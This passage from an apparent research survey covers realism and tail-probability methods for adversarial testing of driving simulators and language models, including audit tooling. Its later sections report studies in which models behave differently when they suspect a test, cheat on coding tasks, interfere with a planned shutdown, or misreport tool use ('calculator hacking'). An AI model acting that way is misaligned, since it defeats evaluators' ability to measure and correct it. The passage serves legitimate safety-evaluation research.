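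SaFeR's model scored 0.773 for realism on ordinary recorded traffic from Waymo, while the next best, a diffusion model, scored 0.764. Cui and colleagues report that in adversarial tests, SaFeR produced more realistic motion than rival methods and its attacks remained strong.

They also write that the limit of 20 guarantees a realistic choice, but this can apply at most to a single step. The search ignores likelihood among the 20 options, so it can pick an unusual move every half-second, far more often than a real driver makes one. Suppose the most likely option has a probability of 10% and the twentieth most likely 1%. Over eight seconds, or 16 steps, a car that always takes the twentieth follows a path 10¹⁶ times less likely than one that always takes the first.

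Diffusion models have a related problem. They generate a scene by removing noise in many small steps, and an adversarial search pushes the scene toward a crash during those steps. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *RiskFlow* that errors build up when the search pushes hard, so vehicles jitter, accelerate abnormally or leave the road. RiskFlow instead generates all the vehicles' actions in one step, then adjusts only the actions of the vehicles closest to a collision. Li and colleagues report consistently better realism than representative competing methods, with comparably dangerous scenes and much less computation. A penalty for leaving the road and a model of vehicle dynamics limit the adjustment, so the traffic model provides a likely starting point but doesn't guarantee that the final path is likely.

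Other researchers have moved away from likelihood. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a handwritten penalty for breaking physical limits and for unnatural driving. This penalty does not lower a manoeuvre's score just for being rare, but it misses any unrealistic behaviour that its designers did not anticipate. *RCG* (2025) bases its attackers on the structure of real crashes, because methods such as SEAL over-optimise for closeness to a collision.

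### When high likelihood is misleading

Likelihood is not a good score for realism, even under a perfect model of the data. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) shows this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time and is tossed 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 300 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 510 heads. Yet anyone who saw 1,000 heads would suspect a fault. So many sequences have about 510 heads that one of them almost always turns up.

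The same happens with many continuous conditions. In a bell curve with 310 factors, like the larger bond model in the bank example, the density is highest on a day when every factor is exactly average. That density is about 10⁶⁷ times that of a typical day, which lies 17.6 from the centre, yet no such day will ever occur. A search for the most likely failure therefore tends to return a path on which every harmless disturbance has its most probable value and only the fatal ones depart from it. Such a path is useful for explaining a failure, but in a real failure the harmless disturbances would vary as usual.

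Density, like distance, depends on the scale that the tester uses. If the retailer's *y* measures the logarithm of the log-normal message delays from the earlier example, scenario A has a delay of 7.4 seconds and scenario B one of 0.43 seconds. Describing the same two days in seconds instead of logarithms raises B's density relative to A's by a factor of 17, to about 8 in 10 million. This happens because a given change in the logarithm covers fewer seconds when the delay is short, so the probability around B is squeezed into a narrower range. Theis gives a starker case, in which values near zero have the highest density on one scale and all values have the same density on another. The probability of a whole region does not change with the scale, as long as the tester converts the region's boundaries too.

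Researchers using generative models to detect unfamiliar data found a third failure, in which a model assigns higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to new examples of the kind it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood by the number of bits the model needs per colour value, with fewer bits meaning higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464 bits and house numbers only 2.389. Each image contains 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, a likelihood ratio of about 2 to the power of 3,300 in favour of the house numbers.

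The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that these models often give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data than to their training data, particularly when the unfamiliar data is simpler.

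These experiments used images, and a traffic model that produces two numbers per step may behave better. But simple scenarios are common in testing too. A message log where an agent sends the same short confirmation a hundred times could well score higher than any genuine log, because each repetition is easy to predict from the ones before it.

An optimiser makes all these weaknesses worse, just as it exploits a simulator's errors. Theis observes that weaknesses in a realism score often show up only once somebody optimises against it.

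### Typicality and the universal critic

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, addressed this problem by testing whether the likelihood is close to the values that the model gives to ordinary data, rather than whether it is high. The house numbers would then look suspicious because their likelihood is too high. The test caught the unfamiliar data in several of the hard cases from their earlier paper.

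Theis argues that typicality is necessary for realism but not sufficient. With a fair coin, every sequence of 1,000 tosses has the same probability, so 1,000 heads passes as typical. With a normal distribution, the test depends only on a scenario's distance from the centre. If the 310 factors are independent, a day on which one factor lies 17.6 standard deviations out and the other 309 are exactly average counts as being as typical as any real day.

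Theis argues that likelihood and typicality don't show whether a scenario came from the reference distribution. They measure how probable the scenario is if it did, but whether it did also depends on what else could have produced it. For example, a fair coin is as likely to land heads a thousand times in a row as to produce any other specific sequence of the same length, but a two-headed coin is a far better explanation for a thousand heads.

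Theis's alternative is the *universal critic*, which scores a scenario *x* against a reference distribution *P*:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

The first term is the length of *x* in bits under the best code for *P*. The second, K(x), is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A high score means that *x* has a much shorter description than its code under *P*. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the first term is always 1,000. A program that prints 1,000 heads might take 100 bits, which gives a score of 900. A typical sequence of heads and tails has no description much shorter than itself, so it scores about zero.

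The score also accounts for other explanations of *x*, because K(x) corresponds to a mixture of every distribution that a computer program can produce, weighted toward simpler ones. The score compares how well this mixture and *P* predict *x*. Up to a constant, a low score therefore means a high probability that *P* was the source. Theis proves that, given enough examples, the critic is as sensitive as any other computable test of this kind.

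The need for several examples matters for adversarial search because it returns scenarios in batches. One car swerving toward the tested car could be chance. If fifty scenarios all contain such a swerve, they share a feature with a short description, and the critic would penalize the whole batch for it. The penalty would correctly indicate that the batch did not come from ordinary traffic. But a tester already knows that a search selected these scenarios, and the penalty gives little information about how often any one of them happens on the road.

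Nobody can compute K(x) exactly, so the critic can only be approximated. Theis cites a rough version by Serrà and colleagues, who replaced K(x) with the size of the image after lossless compression, such as PNG. With this change, the problem of models assigning higher likelihood to unfamiliar images almost disappeared. Theis says it is an open question whether a version of this could withstand an optimiser.

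A better approximation would still have the limits of *P*. If a network fault silences all the retailer's agents for a day, the log is empty. An empty log takes almost no bits to describe, and a model of ordinary days assigns it a probability near zero. The critic would therefore reject it as strongly as it rejects a thousand heads, although the fault was real. The rejection is correct in Theis's sense, because the log did not come from an ordinary day. But the retailer needs to know how often its network fails, and a model of ordinary days does not contain that information.

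## Probability of a whole class of failures

Any exact scenario, such as scenario A's point at (3, 3) or one particular 300-word reply from a language model, has a probability of zero or close to it. The retailer needs to know how often its warehouses will fill with unwanted goods, whatever the demand and delay. This is the total probability of all the scenarios that end in that failure.

The total probability depends on how far the failure extends around the point the search returned. Suppose the retailer's agents fail only when demand and delay both lie within 0.1 of 3. Under the bell curve, that happens about 1 day in 35,000. If they instead fail whenever *x* + *y* is at least 6, a slightly smaller surge causes the same failure when messages are slightly slower, and failures happen about 1 day in 2,500. A search could return scenario A in either case, with the same distance and density.

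Severity offers a convenient way to draw the boundary of the class. The *exceedance probability* is the probability, under a stated reference distribution, that severity reaches a given level τ:

p(τ) = P(severity ≥ τ)

For the retailer, severity could be the number of pallets of unwanted stock, and τ could be 500. The simplest way to estimate p(τ) is to draw days at random from the reference distribution, simulate each one and count the failures. If the true probability is 2 in 10,000, then 10,000 simulated days contain two failures on average, but quite often none or four. Reducing the typical error to 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 500,000 simulated days.

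### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced *subset simulation* in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities with far fewer runs. It breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. To reach 500 pallets, a day must first reach 40, then 120, then 260. The method estimates the probability of each step among the days that reached the previous level, then multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of reaching 500.

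The tester starts with 100 days drawn at random from the reference distribution and finds the level that the worst ten reach, say 40 pallets. Starting from those ten days, the tester repeatedly makes small changes to the shocks until there are 100 days that all reach at least 40 pallets, then looks at the worst ten of those. Each level is where the worst tenth of the current sample begins, so the tester doesn't choose the levels in advance.

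| Sample of 100 days | Days that go further | Running probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any day | 10 reach 40 pallets | 1 in 10 |
| Days with at least 40 pallets | 10 reach 120 pallets | 1 in 100 |
| Days with at least 120 pallets | 10 reach 260 pallets | 1 in 1,000 |
| Days with at least 260 pallets | 20 reach 500 pallets | 2 in 10,000 |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. This takes 370 runs, 100 for the first sample and 90 for each of the other three. A set of 370 random days would contain 0.07 failures on average.

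This looks much like an ordinary adversarial search, but the tester accepts fewer changes. An ordinary search accepts any change that makes the outcome worse. In subset simulation, a change must keep the day above the current level and pass a test against the reference distribution. If a shock follows a bell curve and is independent of the others, a move from 3.0 to 3.2 standard deviations passes the second test only 54% of the time, because the density at 3.2 is 54% of the density at 3.0. A move back to 2.8 always passes that test. When a change fails either test, the tester counts the old day again. This keeps the sample in the proportions of the reference distribution within the class, so the running probability stays meaningful.

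The method has two weaknesses. The days in each sample descend from the same ten starting points and resemble one another, so the estimate is less precise than one from 100 independent days. The method also needs mild failures that lead toward severe ones. If the worst outcome comes from a fault that looks harmless until the damage occurs, such as an agent misreading the unit on an order form, the early levels may steer the search toward other failures, and the estimate will leave that outcome out. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that most unwanted behaviours of language models are yes-or-no. An agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't, so there are no intermediate levels to climb.

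### RARETRAP

Subset simulation also needs a reference distribution in which small changes are possible, and text does not obviously have one. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built one for their system RARETRAP in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They use a second language model, the surrogate, which represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a point in a high-dimensional space. RARETRAP draws 200 numbers from a bell curve, and a fixed random projection turns them into 40 points in that space, spread out roughly as the surrogate's tokens are. It then replaces each point with the nearest token to form a 40-token prompt. A small change to the 200 numbers usually changes only some of the tokens, so subset simulation can make its small changes to the numbers.

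Eshra and colleagues measured the severity of two behaviours that waste computing power, long replies and repetition. For length, the usual threshold was 20,000 tokens. For repetition, they used a score based on the share of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences in the reply. The score is zero when no sequence recurs and approaches one when the model repeats itself endlessly, and the threshold was 0.99. They tested ten open-weight models on both measures, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length alone. Across 42 combinations of model, surrogate and behaviour, each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 queries. In 16 cases, they stopped after 200 prompts because at least 20 had already caused the failure.

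One run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 closely matches the retailer's example, but with samples of 1,000 prompts instead of 100. The level rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243, and 23% of the last sample reached this run's threshold of 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability was 2.33 in 10,000, from 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced less than one such reply on average. In four cases where direct sampling was also feasible, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval of the direct estimate. The paper makes no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

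Eshra and colleagues call their probabilities "controlled reference measures" and warn against treating them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. RARETRAP picks tokens by their position in a geometric space, so its prompts need not read like anything a person would type. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Their results show why the warning matters. Replies from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but on 0.93% when the surrogate was the small model Qwen3-0.6B, a 59-fold difference for the same model. With Nemotron as its own surrogate, switching to a projection that ignored how the tokens are spread cut the median reply from the cap of 20,003 tokens to 592.

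Eshra and colleagues argue that a fixed surrogate still gives a common basis for comparing models. The two newest open models in their study allow a small test of this, because they evaluated both under the same two surrogate distributions. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was more prone to repetition than Qwen3.8-27B under both, but the size of the gap depended on the surrogate. Nemotron was 1.2 times as prone under one and 7 times as prone under the other.

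### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to them instead in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails once in 5,000 attempts will usually look safe if a tester tries it once, but its elicitation probability still gives information about worse queries outside the test.

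Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of queries. If Q(*n*) is the level that one query in *n* exceeds, then −ln Q(*n*) falls by a roughly constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. In a made-up example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.03% and one in 1,000 has one above 1.8%. The values of −ln Q are about 8 and 4, so the factor is one half. Continuing the pattern gives 2 for one query in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of about 14% and 37%. So even if hardly anything went wrong in a test of 1,000 queries, the forecast would be that a deployment 100 times larger will include a query that fails more than a third of the time.

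The researchers tested their forecasts by having a language model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then predicting the worst of a large set from a small sample. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but simply counting failures in 900 queries would often find none. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, because testing larger ones would have cost too much. A developer who forecasts from thousands of queries to billions is extrapolating across about six.

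The total risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to elicit a failure. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting one, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Measuring a small elicitation probability directly can mean asking the same question thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling* to reduce the number of replies needed. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the altered version and correct for the change. If the altered version is 50 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also found that testing each request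 once can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they recorded only its single most predictable answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

### Replaying real traffic

These forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. To try to ensure this, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off just after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and other models grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four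 releases.

For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the types of prohibited content where the methods could be compared, it was right 92% of the time. A standard test built from prompts that had caused trouble before was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. So known bad cases were a poor guide to frequency, even though they came from real use.

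The forecasts were weaker where little had changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the forecasts. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

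The rarer a failure is, the more likely the method is to miss it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling, but add that this would not help with failures that only new tools or features make possible.

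Deployment simulation draws on real conversations but can't reach the rarest failures, while RARETRAP reaches further into the tail of a distribution that resembles no real use. Running subset simulation on real traffic would require a way to change a conversation slightly and calculate how much more or less probable the new version is. Conversation logs alone don't provide this. A generative model trained on them could, but it would bring back the problems of likelihood under a learned model.

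### Searching for the class itself

A search can also look for classes directly, as Rahn and colleagues do with categories of queries in abstractive red-teaming. One of their two algorithms uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The other keeps a pool of the worst queries found so far, uses a strong language model to turn what they have in common into a new category, and tests that category with fresh queries. Across seven models and 12 rules of conduct, both algorithms found worse categories than random sampling of categories from natural data with the same number of queries. The second tended to improve faster when the number of queries was small.

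Finding a category of queries that often cause failures is more useful than finding a single such prompt, because users who have never seen the prompt can still ask questions in the category. But the average rating that guides the search doesn't measure how often users ask those questions, which also affects the number of failures. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a category and 20% of the replies to it break the rule, the category produces one failure per 250,000 queries, or 40 a day in a service that handles 10 million queries a day. Adding details to the category's description can raise the failure rate while reducing the share of queries it covers, so the highest-scoring category may not cause the most harm.

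The propensity bound (PRBO), from the non-profit research lab Transluce, covers the other factor, how often the model misbehaves once it receives a prompt. According to *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's page on partner organisations, the PRBO is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's replies meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts and used the bound to guide them. The agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led some openly available models to encourage self-harm.

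Suppose a stand-in model writes only replies that show the behaviour, and each is 1,000 times as probable from the stand-in as from the model under test. The stand-in's replies have a total probability of 1, so the same replies have a total probability of 1/1,000 under the tested model. This is a lower bound on how common the behaviour is. The true figure may be much higher, because the tested model can also show the behaviour in replies that the stand-in never writes. A high bound is therefore strong evidence that the behaviour is a real tendency, but a low one may only mean that the stand-in imitates the tested model poorly.

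Realistic imitations of a model's rare behaviours are hard to produce. Xun and colleagues collected a billion short replies from a small language model to get true examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000, and compared these with imitations produced in various ways. Writing a special prompt or altering the model's activations took little compute, but the resulting replies differed greatly from the true examples. Training on true examples gave closer imitations but took about a million uses of the model, mostly to find the examples. An auditor who elicits a behaviour with little compute may therefore identify the right class and still get a misleading picture of its typical members.

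Frequencies measured inside a search need similar care. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies from its own audits, because the search targeted interesting failures and often tailored scenarios to the models it was testing. A different rate for another model might only mean that the search had not found the version of the scenario that would make that model fail.

### How much the choice of inputs matters

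These probabilities all depend on the distribution of inputs, but some depend on it far more than others. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. This suggests that an old sample of real conversations is a tolerable substitute for a new one when forecasting fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chat.

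The rates of rare failures are more sensitive to changes in traffic, because a few inputs can account for most of the risk. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a failure happens only in one kind of conversation, which makes up 1 in 100,000 conversations, and occurs in 20% of those. The overall rate is 2 in a million. If a new feature makes such conversations 50 times as common, the rate rises to 1 in 10,000, although more than 99.9% of the traffic has not changed. A comparison of the old and new traffic could easily miss the difference.

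People who want a model to fail make this worse, because they change their queries in response to its answers. Jones and colleagues did not study such adaptation, and their forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same fixed distribution. The retailer's agents cause a similar problem without any ill intent. Each agent's inputs are messages from the others, so replacing the model behind one agent changes the inputs of all the others, and any probability estimated before the replacement was for a different system.

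The retailer can at least check whether its decision depends on which distribution it chooses. Under the bell curve, *x* + *y* reaches 6, as in scenario A, about 1 day in 2,500. Under the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, it does so about 1 day in 220. Either way, the retailer should expect the failure within about seven years, which may well justify a repair. For the counterpart of scenario B, in which *x* − *y* reaches 6, the probability is 1 day in 100 billion under the bell curve and 1 day in 2,900 under the t-distribution. Subset simulation could estimate the probability accurately under either distribution, but it could not determine which distribution describes the retailer's days.

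## Whether a judge can tell the scenario from a real record

Likelihood and exceedance probability both need a reference distribution. For a day of messages between agents or a long conversation with a chatbot, a tester often has many real records but no reliable distribution. The tester can still measure naturalness, though not plausibility, by mixing generated scenarios with the real records and asking a person, a trained classifier or a language model to tell them apart.

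### The best possible judge

Suppose the retailer's simulator writes message logs for whole days. A judge sees equal numbers of real and simulated logs, one at a time, and labels each as real or simulated. Half of the real logs contain a message that an agent sent twice by mistake, but only a tenth of the simulated logs do, and the logs are otherwise alike. The judge's best strategy is to call a log real if it contains a duplicate and simulated otherwise. This correctly labels 50% of the real logs and 90% of the simulated ones, or 70% overall.

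More generally, let P(x) be the share of real records that are of kind x, and Q(x) the share of generated records of that kind. Then

best accuracy = ½ + ¼ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over every kind of record. In the example it is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which gives 70% again. The sum is zero only if every kind of record is equally common in both sets. So if the best possible judge cannot beat chance, the two distributions match.

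The principle also works when the judge sees one real and one generated record side by side and has to pick the real one. In the example, the best judge picks correctly 70% of the time and mistakes the simulated log for the real one in the other 30% of pairs. If the distributions matched, it would make that mistake 50% of the time.

A judge that reliably beats chance at telling scenarios from real records has found a real difference between them, but one that does no better than chance may have missed a difference, because nobody has the best possible judge. When two judges disagree, the tester should therefore believe the one that better separates scenarios from real records.

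### What a classifier's score means

The most direct way to approximate the best judge is to train a classifier to tell the scenarios from real records. The tester trains it on some of the records and measures its accuracy on the rest, because a classifier can memorise its training records. With 200 held-out records, guessing gives an accuracy between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so 55% accuracy doesn't show a difference.

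The classifier also gives each record a score *s*, its estimate of the probability that the record is real. If it trained on equal numbers of real and generated records and its estimates are accurate, then

s / (1 − s) = P(x) / Q(x)

A retailer's log with a duplicated message scores 0.83, because such logs are five times as common among real records as among simulated ones. The score depends only on the ratio of these two frequencies, not on how high they are. If an event happens on one day in a million both in reality and in the simulator, its log scores 0.5.

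A classifier can also rely on differences that don't matter. If the simulator rounds every time to the nearest second and the real message system doesn't, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy without using anything the agents did. Triess, Rist and colleagues (2022), in *A Realism Metric for Generated LiDAR Point Clouds*, addressed this problem for the laser scans that self-driving cars use. They trained a network to sort scans from seven datasets into real, simulated and distorted ones. Other networks were trained to identify each scan's dataset, and the main network was penalised whenever they succeeded. This encouraged it to use features that all real scans share rather than features specific to one dataset. Triess and colleagues also note that the ordinary classifier test needs a newly trained classifier for each comparison and provides no absolute measure of realism.

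### The Sim Agents score for traffic

Driving researchers share a public benchmark for naturalness, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). A simulator gets a map and about one second of recorded movement, and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for everyone in the scene, up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Montali and colleagues call a simulator realistic when its distribution of driving scenarios is the same as the real one, which restates the principle of the best possible judge. They point out that counting collisions would not be enough, because a simulator in which no cars move would have no collisions.

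Each recorded second has only one recorded continuation, so nobody can compare the two distributions directly. The challenge instead measures, separately for ten features, how probable the recorded continuation is among the simulated ones. For speed, it sorts all the simulated speeds of one car into bins 2.5 metres per second wide. If the real car was moving at 9 metres per second at some moment, and 40% of its simulated speeds fall in the bin from 7.5 to 10, that moment scores 0.4. The car's speed score is the geometric mean over all moments, so a few very low values can pull it down sharply.

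Collisions, driving off the road and running red lights count once per simulated version. If the real car did not crash but 8 of its 32 simulated versions did, the score for collisions is 0.75. A weighted average then combines the ten features. Fauth (2025), in *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics*, lists the weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.25 |
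| Any driving off the road | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest object | 0.10 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 |
| Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 0.05 each |
| Distance to the edge of the road | 0.05 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 |

Even a perfect simulator scores below 1. Suppose a real car speeds up and spends two seconds in each of four speed bins. If all 32 simulated versions repeat the recording exactly, the car still scores only 0.25 for speed, because the histogram pools all eight seconds and a quarter of the values lie in each bin. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a score of 0.8330 for the recorded data itself. In its table, the best model scores 0.7855 and the next best 0.7852, while a simulator in which everyone keeps a constant velocity scores 0.3985. The two leading models are therefore nearly 90% of the way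 from the constant-velocity simulator's score to that of the recordings. Waymo is not hosting a formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open (Waymo, *Challenges*).

A high score is weaker evidence of realism than it looks. In a test from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model that learned from 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. One that learned mostly by driving against copies of itself scored 0.725, although it collided less often and completed more of its trips. The official score also covers only a chosen subset of road users, about 2 to 15 per scene by Fauth's count. A car outside that subset could drive through a wall without lowering the score, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds the rates of abnormal events among all moving road users.

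The recordings contain errors too. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, checked 5,000 recorded scenes and found that 4.2% of the paths had a collision and 16.3% went off the road. The collisions are almost certainly labelling mistakes, since the dataset records ordinary driving. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver that followed the recorded paths exactly but never collided or left the road. This driver scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

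### Fidelity and diversity

Researchers who generate images measure fidelity and diversity separately, because a single score cannot show whether a generator produces things that never happen or leaves out things that do. *Fidelity* is the share of generated records that lie within the range of the real ones, and *diversity* is the share of real records that lie within the range of the generated ones. Fauth adapted these measures to traffic.

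One common method turns each record into a point and draws a sphere around every real point, just large enough to reach its third or fifth nearest real neighbour. A generated record counts as realistic if it falls inside any sphere. This is close to the test missing from Laughter's near-collisions, because the size of each sphere depends on how far apart real neighbours are.

The method is weak when a real record is isolated, because that record gets a very large sphere. If the retailer's logs contain one unusual day at (2, −2), its nearest neighbours are far away, and its sphere may be large enough to include scenario B at (3, −3). Many other odd scenarios could then pass because of that one day.

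Fauth found that fidelity and diversity helped to diagnose simulated road users but gave less consistent results for whole generated scenes. Fauth also cites a systematic study in which none of the current measures passed every basic sanity check, even on simple distributions. The study concluded that all of them are poor at judging a model in absolute terms. A tester might use them to compare two generators, but a fidelity of 0.9 does not show that the generated scenarios are realistic.

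### Sets made only of failures

All these scores compare a generated set with ordinary records, but an adversarial search returns only unusual scenarios. Cornelisse measured the effect on the Sim Agents score. On scenes without recorded collisions, 32 exact copies of the real driving scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each copy, with no other change, lowered the score to 0.57. The loss of 0.25 is the entire weight of the collision feature. A driver who moved at random scored 0.454, so the otherwise perfect driving scored closer to random movement than to the recordings. Adding many collisions to a single copy hardly changed the score, because the collision feature depends only on whether each copy contains one.

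A classifier would rate such scenarios even lower. Under the bell curve, the retailer's warehouses fill up through the mechanism of scenario A about 1 day in 2,500. Suppose a search returns only such days, and each log is exactly what a real failure of this kind would produce. These days make up 1 in 2,500 of the real logs and all of the generated ones, so an accurate classifier gives each of them a score of 0.0004. The score measures only how rare the failure is, not the quality of the logs, and the tester already knew that rarity or could have estimated it with subset simulation.

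The remedy is to compare the generated failures with real failures, or with real near-misses if there are too few failures. The judge can then no longer use the failure itself as a clue. If the perfect logs in the example went up against real logs of the same failure, they would score 0.5. The comparison now answers a narrower question, which is whether a failure would look like this if it happened. The tester has to supply the other half:

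P(scenario) = P(failure) × P(scenario, given a failure)

The judge tests only the last factor. A generated crash can be indistinguishable from real crashes of its kind even if that kind happens only once in a century.

Near-misses usually end with someone braking or swerving in time, and crashes often don't, so a judge may learn to detect only that reaction. Comparing only the seconds before anyone reacts would reduce this problem. The near-misses and generated failures also have to match in severity, because a search keeps its worst cases, and a judge can separate extreme failures from mild ones by severity alone, without finding anything unnatural in them. Real near-misses are also scarce. With 20 near-misses and 20 generated failures held out for testing, a classifier that guesses can still reach 65% accuracy by chance. The retailer has an even harder time, since its logs contain no failures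 of either kind. Its closest equivalent to a near-miss is a day when stock rose well above normal and then came down.

### Petri's realism filter

An unnatural scenario causes a second problem with AI models, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

Petri's audits are easy to tell from real records because the user's messages and the tool results are made up. A tester writes a short instruction, called a seed, that describes what to test. One language model, the auditor, then plays the user over many turns and invents the results of any tools that the tested model calls. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, a language model acting as a realism filter checks each of the auditor's moves before the tested model receives it, and sends back any that look too implausible for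 a rewrite.

The filter is supposed to remove only some of the clues. Inconsistent tool results and unrealistic user messages are faults of the simulated environment, and the auditor can fix them. Other clues come from the task itself, such as access to sensitive information or contradictory goals, and removing them would often remove what the seed was meant to test. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between the two kinds is not always clear, and that the filter sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

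Anthropic measured how often ten models said or showed in their reasoning that they suspected a test. For Claude models, the median drop in this rate was 37.2% with the filter alone, 21.7% with rewritten seeds alone and 47.3% with both. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic suggested that the temptations in the more natural audit had become so inconspicuous that some models missed them, which would make it a weaker test.

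### The realism win rate

A model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (March 2026), therefore used a pairwise test, in which a language model sees an audit transcript next to one from real use and judges which is real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as the real one. They preferred this to having the judge rate each transcript on its own, partly because it sometimes confidently rated real sessions as tests.

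Their main experiment used five audits of a coding assistant that each gave it a chance to cheat on its task. They ran each audit ten times and compared every transcript with 25 real sessions in which Kissane had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Standard Petri had a win rate of 4.6%. When they gave the auditor real *system prompts* (the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation), tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, the win rate rose to 32.8%. Material less closely related to the audits worked only slightly less well.

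Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. Suspicion may make little difference to the model in this kind of task, in which case the older, clumsier audits measured the right thing. Or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise, since the judge picked the real session in about two thirds of the pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure that it is, or is not, in a test. If so, an improvement from 4.6% to 32.8% might fall entirely outside the range that affects behaviour. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

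The method did far worse in a higher-stakes audit, in which a model learned that it was about to be shut down and had an opportunity to interfere. The win rate was close to zero even with the real material, because the story itself made the audit recognizable. A more detailed and realistic seed raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%.

### Real conversations that look fake

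For the high-stakes audit, Kissane and colleagues used a reference set of 30 real transcripts: ten coding sessions, ten WildChat conversations that involved misuse or harmful requests, and ten WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. They also had judges compare these real transcripts with one another. Because both transcripts in each pair were real, an unbiased judge should pick each kind as the real one about half the time. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently identified the harmful conversations as fake and picked the coding sessions as real most often. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

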